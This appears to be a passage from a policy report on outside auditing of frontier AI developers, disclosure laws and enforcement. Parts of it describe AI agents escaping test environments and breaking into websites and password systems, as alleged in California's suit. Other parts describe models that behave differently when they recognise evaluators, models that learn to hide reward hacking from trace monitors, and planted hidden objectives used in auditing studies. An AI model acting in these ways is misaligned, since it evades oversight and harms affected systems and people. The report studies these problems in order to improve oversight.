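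Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement but changed nothing. The published review lists nine minor problems and three significant ones, none of which METR thought serious enough to overturn the conclusion. An earlier draft listed 17 minor problems and six significant ones, some of which Anthropic fixed before publication.

Anthropic made small redactions to its own report and marked each one where it occurred. They covered details such as how it filters training data and how its models differ from one another. METR thought the redactions struck a reasonable balance, and it persuaded Anthropic to describe in general terms the redacted facts that mattered most to the argument. METR could not publish the checklist answers, but a reader in 2025 could still follow nearly the whole argument and see where an outsider disagreed with it.

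### A conclusion without enough support

METR (2026) reviewed another sabotage report in March, this time on Claude Opus 4.6, and again saw an unredacted version. Two months later, it was much more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In automated research, AI does the work of AI researchers and so speeds up its own development. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about this risk.

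Much of the problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. The overall argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. For example, 20 engineers at a company might all say that a model couldn't replace them, even if the company was working twice as fast as the year before.

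A careful reader of the public report could have noticed only some of this. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had also shared with METR the survey questions, details of how it followed up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results of its own monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had also seen five passages that were missing from the public version.

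METR's verdict meant that Anthropic had not made its case, not that the risk was high. An evaluator that can only read a company's argument will often be unable to conclude more than this. To determine the actual risk, it needs the data the company used, and preferably some the company did not think to use.

### Employee-like access

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the team's six members have company hardware, a place to work and roughly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's risk analysis but kept the right to redact non-public information.

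Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms, which allowed Anthropic to block publication or cut any part of the text. They saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

By the time of the October announcement, other METR staff had been at Anthropic for two months, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, with about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included measurements from different stages of training, the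 compute used in each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

This access was far deeper than in 2025, but it had gaps. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore still relied on Anthropic's records and its employees' memories.

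### What METR found in November

In an assessment published on 5 November, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on tasks specified well enough to grade about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. METR fitted a trend to the scores of Anthropic's models and found that they had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa points out, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure dropped to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are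 less tuned to benchmarks than others.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, though Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave those polls very little weight, as it had with the February survey.

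On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the public and private versions of the company's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

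The public statement was consistent with the private number, since 1.97 is less than two, but it still gave readers the wrong impression. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

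This is the best example so far of why inside access is useful. Neither testing Anthropic's models nor carefully reading the public report could have shown that the company was more worried in private than in public.

Part of what METR learned about the speed-up through its access was already public. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone who believed that figure would have been about halfway from those expectations to METR's finding.

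### What readers can still check

In 2025 Anthropic redacted a few details of its own report but nothing in METR's review. In November 2026 it redacted METR's report, and METR disclosed that the redactions removed a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of the forecasts and of possible bottlenecks.

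Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other labs. This is plausible, because if METR had published which kinds of research idea were producing the most progress, competitors would have tried them, and someone worried about the pace of AI should not want that. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed.

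Some of METR's conclusions are much easier to check than others:

| METR's conclusion | What readers can check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast | The method, and released models' results on public benchmarks | Scores of unreleased models |
| Growth in compute is not the cause | Outside estimates of compute, which are rough | Anthropic's own records |
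| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Whether the published reasons make sense | Interviews and redacted measurements |
| No clear bottleneck will stop the acceleration | Very little | The redacted analysis |
| The public August report understated the acceleration | The wording of the public report | METR's account of the private one |

Even the first row depends on undisclosed information. Mowshowitz notes that, based on released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including unreleased models strengthens the case for a lasting acceleration, but outsiders cannot test them. The fourth row matters most for predicting what happens next and is the hardest to check.

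METR disclosed that a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Anthropic dropped one planned check before METR had reached any conclusion, which METR also disclosed. The check would have examined how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. Readers therefore know that this question went unanswered, but an evaluator that a company can stop partway will still tend to answer the questions the company doesn't mind.

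None of this was quite an audit, because METR was estimating a quantity, and no standard exists for how fast a company's research may accelerate. METR had already explained in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything. The November work resembles the second level of the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose in its length and its use of interviews and records, but it covered only one question. Like an audit at that level, it relied on the company not lying.

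### Models that behave differently when watched

Even with honest records and helpful staff, a model may not behave normally in front of an auditor. In its August 2026 experiment, the nonprofit AI lab Transluce changed only who seemed to be asking, so any difference in the answers came from that change. The models were more cautious with people who seemed to work at an AI lab, and their reasoning was longer and more critical, according to Krywko, though the effects were small on average.

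A small average effect can hide a large effect on the few questions that matter. For example, a model might change its answer to only one question in 200 when it recognises an evaluator, but that question could be about disabling a monitoring system.

When older models mentioned in their reasoning traces that they had recognised the user, an auditor could search for such remarks and discount the affected answers. That check doesn't work on newer models, which adapt without saying they have recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "we don't really know how to solve it as a field".

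One possible explanation comes from an experiment at OpenAI. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks where it could take shortcuts, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model read its reasoning, and the researchers penalised the first model when it wrote about cheating. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide its intentions but kept taking shortcuts. Someone monitoring only the traces would have thought the model had become much more honest, when it had become more secretive. Baker and colleagues advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on reasoning traces.

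Nobody has shown that this is why the newer models in Transluce's experiment stopped writing about recognising people. They may have become good enough at it that they no longer need to reason about it in writing. METR warned of something similar in its 2025 review. It argued that Opus 4 could learn in training to recognise a test without saying so, and that Anthropic had therefore overstated how far it could rule out the problem. METR still thought the risk was low, mainly because the model was not very capable, but that reason gets weaker with each generation of models.

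So a trace is useful evidence only to someone who knows how the developer trained the model, which is another reason to value METR's checklist question about training pressure. Auditors can also use Transluce's method of giving a model the same request twice, once as a lab employee and once as an ordinary customer. Different responses would be a clear warning, but matching responses would prove less because the model might have recognised both requests as tests.

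### What access to the internals adds

Researchers have planted problems in models and asked auditors to find them, to test how much deeper access helps. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit quirks in the automatic graders that developers use in training. They had invented these quirks and taught them to the model through fake documents. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

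The comparison is between three teams and one, which is too few to support success rates of 100% and 0%. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison doesn't show how much each helped. The data may also have made the job unusually easy, because a team could search it for documents describing the graders' quirks, and a real model's bad behaviors are unlikely to come with written descriptions.

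AI auditors have done worse at the same puzzle. In *Automated Auditing* (2025), Bricken and colleagues built an agent that could question the model and use tools to examine its internals. It found the answer in 13% of its attempts, and 42% of the time when the researchers combined findings from many attempts.

Later work gives less support to the idea that more access always helps. *AuditBench* (2026) tested an AI auditor on 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that the models did not disclose when asked. Tools for looking inside the models helped in some cases, but the auditor did best with tools that generated a wide variety of prompts and needed no access to the models' internals. Some tools that worked well on their own did little to help the auditor, which suggests that it could not make good use of their output.

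In its pilot review of the 2025 experiments, METR found it unsurprising that auditors could catch such broad, common and easily triggered behaviours, especially with access to the training data. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic would catch much rarer or more sophisticated problems, and thought the experiments revealed little about that. The published success rates are therefore probably too optimistic for the cases people worry about most.

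Interpretability, the study of a network's internal activity, can at its best identify a pattern that appears when, for example, a model recognises a test. Researchers can then suppress the pattern and see whether the model behaves differently. This could help with the models whose traces no longer show whom they have recognised, because the recognition may still be visible inside the network.

An audit can show that a problem exists, but it cannot certify that a model has no hidden aims, because researchers have no complete list of what a network represents and cannot know whether they have looked everywhere. An honest auditor could state that the team searched for signs of deception by certain methods and found none, but not that the model does not deceive. This limitation applies whether auditors can only query the model or can also examine its weights, although access to the weights improves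 the search.

Records of training may be as valuable as the weights. During the pilot review, METR asked about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, what Anthropic had done about it and whether that had worked. Anthropic shared evidence on all of this. An auditor who had full access to the finished model but not to its history might never have known to ask about the persona.

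### Proving which model gave an answer

Even a perfect audit would be worth little if the developer gave auditors a careful version of the model and sold a cheaper or less restricted one. Cryptography can rule this out without making the weights public.

The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the weights. If anyone changes a single weight, the string no longer matches. When the model answers a question, the developer produces a mathematical proof that the answer came from running the committed weights on that input. The auditor or customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the auditor has tested the model with the same commitment, everyone can tell that the answer came from the model the auditor tested.

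Anthropic's FlashProve work addresses this problem. The obstacle has been that proving a calculation takes far more computing than doing it. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, when the run itself would ordinarily take seconds at most. That was fast for the time, and the proof was small, at under 200 kilobytes. But the largest models are many times bigger, and a popular chatbot answers millions of questions a day. A company could reduce the computing needed by proving only a random sample of answers, as long as it could not predict which ones an auditor would pick.

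Auditors who are allowed to run the model can do a cheaper check by taking a sample of real questions and answers, running the questions again with the audited weights, and comparing the answers. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the answers may not match exactly, and the auditors need to decide how much difference is acceptable. The developer also has to trust the auditors with the weights or have them work on its premises.

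A proof of this kind shows which model produced an answer, but not whether that model is safe or what data it was trained on. The proof would be just as valid if the committed model had a hidden aim. It also covers only the answers for which the developer supplies proofs, so it would not reveal a second model that the company used only internally and without a commitment. To find such a model, auditors would need computing records or checks on the hardware.

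### Who would do the work

METR's November assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. If five frontier developers each needed six investigations of that size a year, about 17 people working full time could do them all.

The 17 people will be hard to find because they have to understand frontier training well enough to notice when a measurement is missing, and most people who do already work for a developer or could. The job offer that METR disclosed shows how easily an evaluator can be recruited. A proper audit of the whole company would need many more people. Maurice Chiodo's rule of one expert for every development role would mean dozens of specialists for each company.

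Money seems to be less of a problem, at least for METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It takes no payment from the developers it evaluates, although they give it access to models and free use of them. Relying on donations avoids the conflict of interest that comes with being paid by those developers, but donations seem unlikely to pay for regular audits of an entire industry.

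Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October was in early talks with Hugging Face and several other organisations. More evaluators would reduce dependence on METR's judgement. Accenture can supply large numbers of staff, which a nonprofit cannot, but few consultants have trained a frontier model.

Evaluators also have to keep secrets. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, attackers systematically probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But an organisation that holds several developers' private test results is an attractive target, and a small nonprofit will struggle to match the defences of the companies it evaluates. Having evaluators work on the developer's own hardware reduces this risk, but it lets the developer control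 the equipment.

### What would settle the question

The main gap is that nobody can say how often reviewers such as METR are wrong when they report that a risk is low, because there have been only a handful of reviews and no catastrophe to compare them with.

Larger versions of the planted-problem experiments would show how much each kind of access improves auditors' chance of finding a fault, and how often they report one that is not there. Researchers could prepare 30 models, leave 10 alone and give the other 20 rare, well-hidden faults of the kind METR worries about. They could then randomly assign teams to work with queries only, the weights, the training records, or everything. The case for requiring full access would be weak if it raised the success rate from 20% to 30%, but strong if it raised the rate to 90%.

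The same could be done with a company's paperwork. With the board's approval, a few employees could plant a discrepancy, such as a better result in the system card than in the test log, to see whether the auditors notice it. Banks and airports test their own security in a similar way. An auditor who missed three of four planted discrepancies would know how much confidence to express in the next audit.

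Redaction needs a different test because the worry is about judgement as well as detection. A second team with no ties to METR could examine the redacted evidence from the November assessment and write down its own estimate before reading METR's. If the two teams agreed, readers would have better reason to trust an estimate they cannot check. Anthropic could also promise to publish the redacted evidence once it is two model generations old, when it would be much less useful to competitors. Mowshowitz supports the blunter method of having Congress subpoena the company and read the full report.

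Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing her own views, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can check their work. If a team reports only its verdict, a company can hire a lenient team and nobody will notice. She considers METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in a fairly good example because it included a methods appendix, though METR did not share its prompts or code. The November assessment falls well short of her standard, and METR could not have fixed that without Anthropic's permission.

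## Does disclosure hold developers to account?

So far, disclosure has exposed developers to lawsuits more than to penalties. Of the three state frontier laws, only California's SB 53 has taken effect. By early December 2026, the state had announced no fines under it, although a watchdog had twice accused OpenAI of breaking it. California sued OpenAI in November, but mainly under older consumer and nuisance laws, and no court has yet decided whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

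### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the safety framework that SB 53 requires. The company committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also committed to placing the model in one of three tiers for each risk and applying the safeguards listed for that tier. The EU's Code of Practice specifies the same four risks, so OpenAI probably wrote the document with both sets of rules in mind.

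OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of their system cards gives a tier or has a section for any of the four categories. In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

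OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under a different document, its Preparedness Framework, and disclosed that Astra reached "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. It told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". On that reading, the newer document describes what OpenAI already does and doesn't separately require it to rate every model.

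This answer is reasonable for cyber risk, because the public learned the result under another name. It is much weaker for loss of control, which Midas says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally and kept them private. That might satisfy a promise to assess, but SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and it counts a model escaping its developer's control as a catastrophic risk. Harmful manipulation mostly falls outside the law's definition, so a missing tier there would matter less legally. The attorney general could settle much of this by asking OpenAI for any internal assessments it made.

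Midas had already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February, when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rejected that claim too, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

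Neither accusation has led to a public case under SB 53. The state may have investigated and found nothing, may still be investigating, or may never have started. Prosecutors have good reasons to keep quiet about investigations, but their silence leaves other developers unable to tell whether they have to publish results like these.

### How safety statements became evidence

On 16 November California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the July break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's repeated assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments they could not break out of. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and broke its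 own internal policies. If these allegations are true, the assurances misled customers and the public.

One of those policies is the Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted summary, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring the framework calls for. OpenAI had cited the same framework two months earlier in its answer to Midas.

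Lecher (2026) explains in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that the state's main legal tool is the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state generally needs to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but it does not have to prove intent. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses reasonable ones made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law is therefore easier to use against a company that sincerely overestimated its security. OpenAI could still argue that its assurances were too general to mislead anyone, or that a blog post about research is not a business practice.

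The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Stanciuc (2026) lists the same two claims in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because breaking another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But the state is seeking the older law's penalties of $2,500 per violation, along with disgorgement (giving up money gained through the conduct) and a court order to stop the harm.

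The state alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It is unclear what OpenAI counted, and the total might include both an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that broke into another company's servers. The cases the state describes include attacks or unauthorised access at the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Stanciuc reports that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses, and that others got administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords.

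The public learned the figure of 80 because the state sued. Under SB 53, the public would have received at most an anonymous total once a year, and many of these incidents would probably not have met the law's narrow definitions.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September and, by its account, served a subpoena on the 30th. It said it was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state now says OpenAI sent public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this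 as an accusation of stonewalling.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The state sued 47 days after the subpoena, a short time for a large request, so part of the dispute may be about speed. The lawsuit gives the state more power to get documents, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand them over and decide which redactions are justified. Lawsuits also brought out the tobacco companies' internal documents.

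Pusateri also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. Other developers have reported break-ins by their own models, but that does not rebut the claim that OpenAI's statements about its own testing were misleading. A company can give a false account of how well it has dealt with a problem even if the whole industry has that problem.

### Eight minutes of revenue

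SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing, or about $128,000 a minute. The maximum fine equals about eight minutes of revenue for a company of that size. If the state proved a separate violation for each of the four missing tiers in each of OpenAI's three releases, the fines could total up to $12 million, or about an hour and a half of revenue at Anthropic's rate.

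Managers would weigh the $1 million fine against the cost of complying. Suppose a proper assessment of loss of control delayed a release by a week and cost the company 1% of that week's revenue, or about $13 million. A manager who cared only about money would skip the assessment even if the fine were certain. If the chance of being fined were one in ten, the expected fine would be $100,000, less than the company earns in a minute.

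SB 53's $1 million cap on fines is a much larger burden on smaller companies. A developer at the law's $500 million revenue threshold needs about 17 hours to earn that much. New York and Illinois will allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, which Anthropic earns in 23 minutes. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, or about 11 days of revenue for a company of any size, so it rises with a developer's revenue.

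The $2,500 per violation that California is seeking in its lawsuit looks even smaller, but the total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against each of the two defendants, OpenAI would owe $400,000. If the judge instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians who received a misleading statement, it could owe up to $2.5 billion. Courts have accepted high counts before. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

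### What else a developer could lose

A proven violation could cost a developer more than the fine. A business customer might reconsider its contract, a company selling shares might have to warn investors, and other people could use the finding in their own lawsuits. Several suits that don't depend on SB 53 are already under way:

| Route | Who can use it | What is at stake | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
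| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | No announced case |
| California's consumer and nuisance laws | California's attorney general | $2,500 per violation, disgorgement and a court order | Suit against OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Florida's consumer, nuisance and liability laws | Florida's attorney general | Up to $10,000 per violation, damages and a court order | Suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, June 2026 |
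| California's Unfair Competition Law, private suit | People or groups that have lost money or property | A court order | Suit against five developers, November 2026 |

A court injunction could matter more than any of the fines. A judge could require OpenAI to keep its tests off the internet, monitor them continuously or let outsiders check, and could hold it in contempt if it disobeyed. This would give one company the minimum safety standard that SB 53 lacks. OpenAI said in August that it was already building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring its models' reasoning, according to Lecher. An order might add little at first, but it would make those measures harder to drop when a competitor pulled ahead.

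Florida's case covers harm to ChatGPT's users. The state's Attorney General accuses OpenAI of pursuing profit while knowing that the product was dangerous, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. The ten counts include fraudulent misrepresentation (PPC Land, 2026). Personal liability could change executives' decisions where a fine on the company would not. Federal officials may also act. In October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cited reports that a Federal Trade Commission probe of OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate.

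The effect of reputation is harder to measure. After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Headwaters Wire reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI also paused training its most capable models from 25 September to 1 October. Those six days almost certainly cost OpenAI more than SB 53's maximum fine. But OpenAI may have paused to fix its security, to satisfy officials or to calm the public, so it is unclear how much bad publicity influenced the decision.

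Private groups can sue without waiting for an attorney general. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), advocacy groups including Public Citizen are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They quote the companies' warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's warning, in its share-sale filing of 10 November, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. The groups used that warning the same week Anthropic filed it.

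Their first obstacle will probably be showing that they have lost money or property, which the law requires of private plaintiffs. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted its own resources to respond to the practice it is suing over. They cannot collect the $2,500 penalties, so their case depends on whether a judge will order five companies to change how they develop AI. A separate public-interest law nonprofit has sued OpenAI alone over the Hugging Face attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. That case concerns a specific event, so a judge may find it easier to handle.

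### Two older attempts

New York City's Local Law 144 shows the risk of letting companies decide whether a disclosure rule applies to them. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools each year for race and sex bias. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for audit results and notices to applicants at 391 employers. The students found audit results from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices from 13. The researchers could not determine how many of the others had broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer that posted nothing might have had no such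 tool, read the definition narrowly, or ignored the law.

Nearly all the published audits also reported that the tool selected every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group, a threshold commonly used as a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had a reason to decide that the law did not cover them, and the city did little to check. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

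*Gender Shades*, a study of commercial face-analysis software, was more successful, although no law required it. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested how accurately three companies' products classified faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, for whom no product's error rate was above 1%. The researchers sent the results to the companies, then published them with the companies' names.

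Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named:

| Company | Named in the first study | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first study | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | – | 31.4% |
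| Kairos | No | – | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first study. Amazon and Kairos, which the study had not named, still made many more of these mistakes, which suggests that being named was one reason for the improvement. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so their error rates may also have been falling. The named companies also knew which photographs to expect, and could have improved more on those than on faces in general.

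The face-recognition study carried no fine, so a larger penalty cannot explain why it worked better. The researchers chose the test and ran it on products anyone could buy, so no company could decide it was out of scope. Customers could compare each company's figure with its competitors'. The companies also knew how to fix the problem, for example by training on more varied faces. The New York employers, by contrast, chose their own auditors and, in practice, decided whether the public would see anything.

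OpenAI's missing tiers are closer to the New York case. A reader who finds no tier for loss of control can't tell whether OpenAI skipped the assessment, kept the result private or thinks its framework never required one. Outsiders can't run their own test on an unreleased model. Even a bad result might not lead to a quick repair, because developers don't know how to make a model reliably stay under control, whereas Microsoft knew how to improve its software on darker faces. Comparable public results would probably help most with narrower faults, such as a filter that lets too many dangerous requests through.

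### The incentive to promise less

OpenAI could avoid future complaints like Midas's by deleting the tiers from its framework. SB 53 would allow this as long as OpenAI explained the change publicly. A developer that had never promised tiers would not have faced this dispute. Johnston told Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

The lawsuits create a similar problem for statements outside the frameworks. California is using OpenAI's reassurances against it, and the advocacy groups are using the companies' warnings against those companies. The numbers of agents in the state's complaint match those published by the investigators OpenAI invited in. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to reassure less, warn less and invite fewer investigators, which would protect the company but leave the public less informed.

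Staying silent is risky too, though. Business customers want answers, investors can sue over missing warnings, and a cover-up discovered later looks worse than an early admission. The state's claim also depends on OpenAI's assurances being misleading, so a company that described its testing accurately would have less to fear from this kind of suit than one that exaggerated.

Legislators could remove much of the incentive to leave risks out of safety frameworks by deciding what every large developer must report. If SB 53 required a loss-of-control result for each new model, measured in a specified way, a developer would gain nothing by omitting that risk from its framework. Incident reports need a different solution, because a developer can usually choose how hard to look for incidents. In American aviation, pilots who report their own unintentional violations within ten days can usually avoid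 a penalty, which gives safety officials information they might otherwise never receive. A similar rule for AI could protect developers that report incidents promptly and completely, while leaving them liable for the harm itself and for anything they hid.

Precise promises at least make it easy to tell whether a company kept them. In October 2025, as part of a deal with California's attorney general that let it restructure, OpenAI agreed to add a director to its nonprofit board within a year who did not also sit on its company board. It appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026, before the deadline. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* complains that only two of the 11 directors are now separate in this way, and that OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". That may be a fair criticism of the agreement, but it is easy to check whether OpenAI complied with this part of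 it, because the promise specified a number and a date. The attorney general also had the power to object to the restructuring, which OpenAI badly wanted.

### Counting kept promises

Researchers could repeat the New York exercise on AI developers by listing every checkable promise in each safety framework, comparing it with each model released since January 2026, and marking it as kept, broken or impossible to judge. If most promises were impossible to judge, the frameworks would be too vague to enforce. For each broken promise, researchers could record whether the developer corrected it, the state acted or nothing happened. Auditors in Illinois will have to do part of this work from 2028, with access to confidential documents.

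The same list would show whether developers are promising less. Researchers could compare the frameworks that companies published before SB 53 took effect with those in force on the day California sued OpenAI and those in force a year later. If the number of specific promises fell at several companies after the lawsuit, that would suggest the perverse incentive is real. If it fell only at OpenAI, the cause might be specific to OpenAI, such as a new internal policy.

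The public may never learn from the lawsuit whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading, because companies and attorneys general often settle without any admission of wrongdoing. A settlement could still be useful if it required OpenAI to publish the list of more than 80 incidents and let an outsider verify its new safeguards. If OpenAI only paid money and removed some sentences from its website, other developers would mainly learn to be careful about what they write.

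## Likely outcomes by 2028

By the end of 2028, outside auditors will probably know much more about frontier developers than they do now, while the public will get short summaries of what the auditors found. Some of this is already scheduled. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's audit duty begins a year later. The biggest uncertainty is Congress, which could replace the state laws with a national one.

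### New York's audit bills

New York dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act, but some legislators want to restore it. The Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would make large developers hire a third-party verifier every year. The Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) followed in July with the same text.

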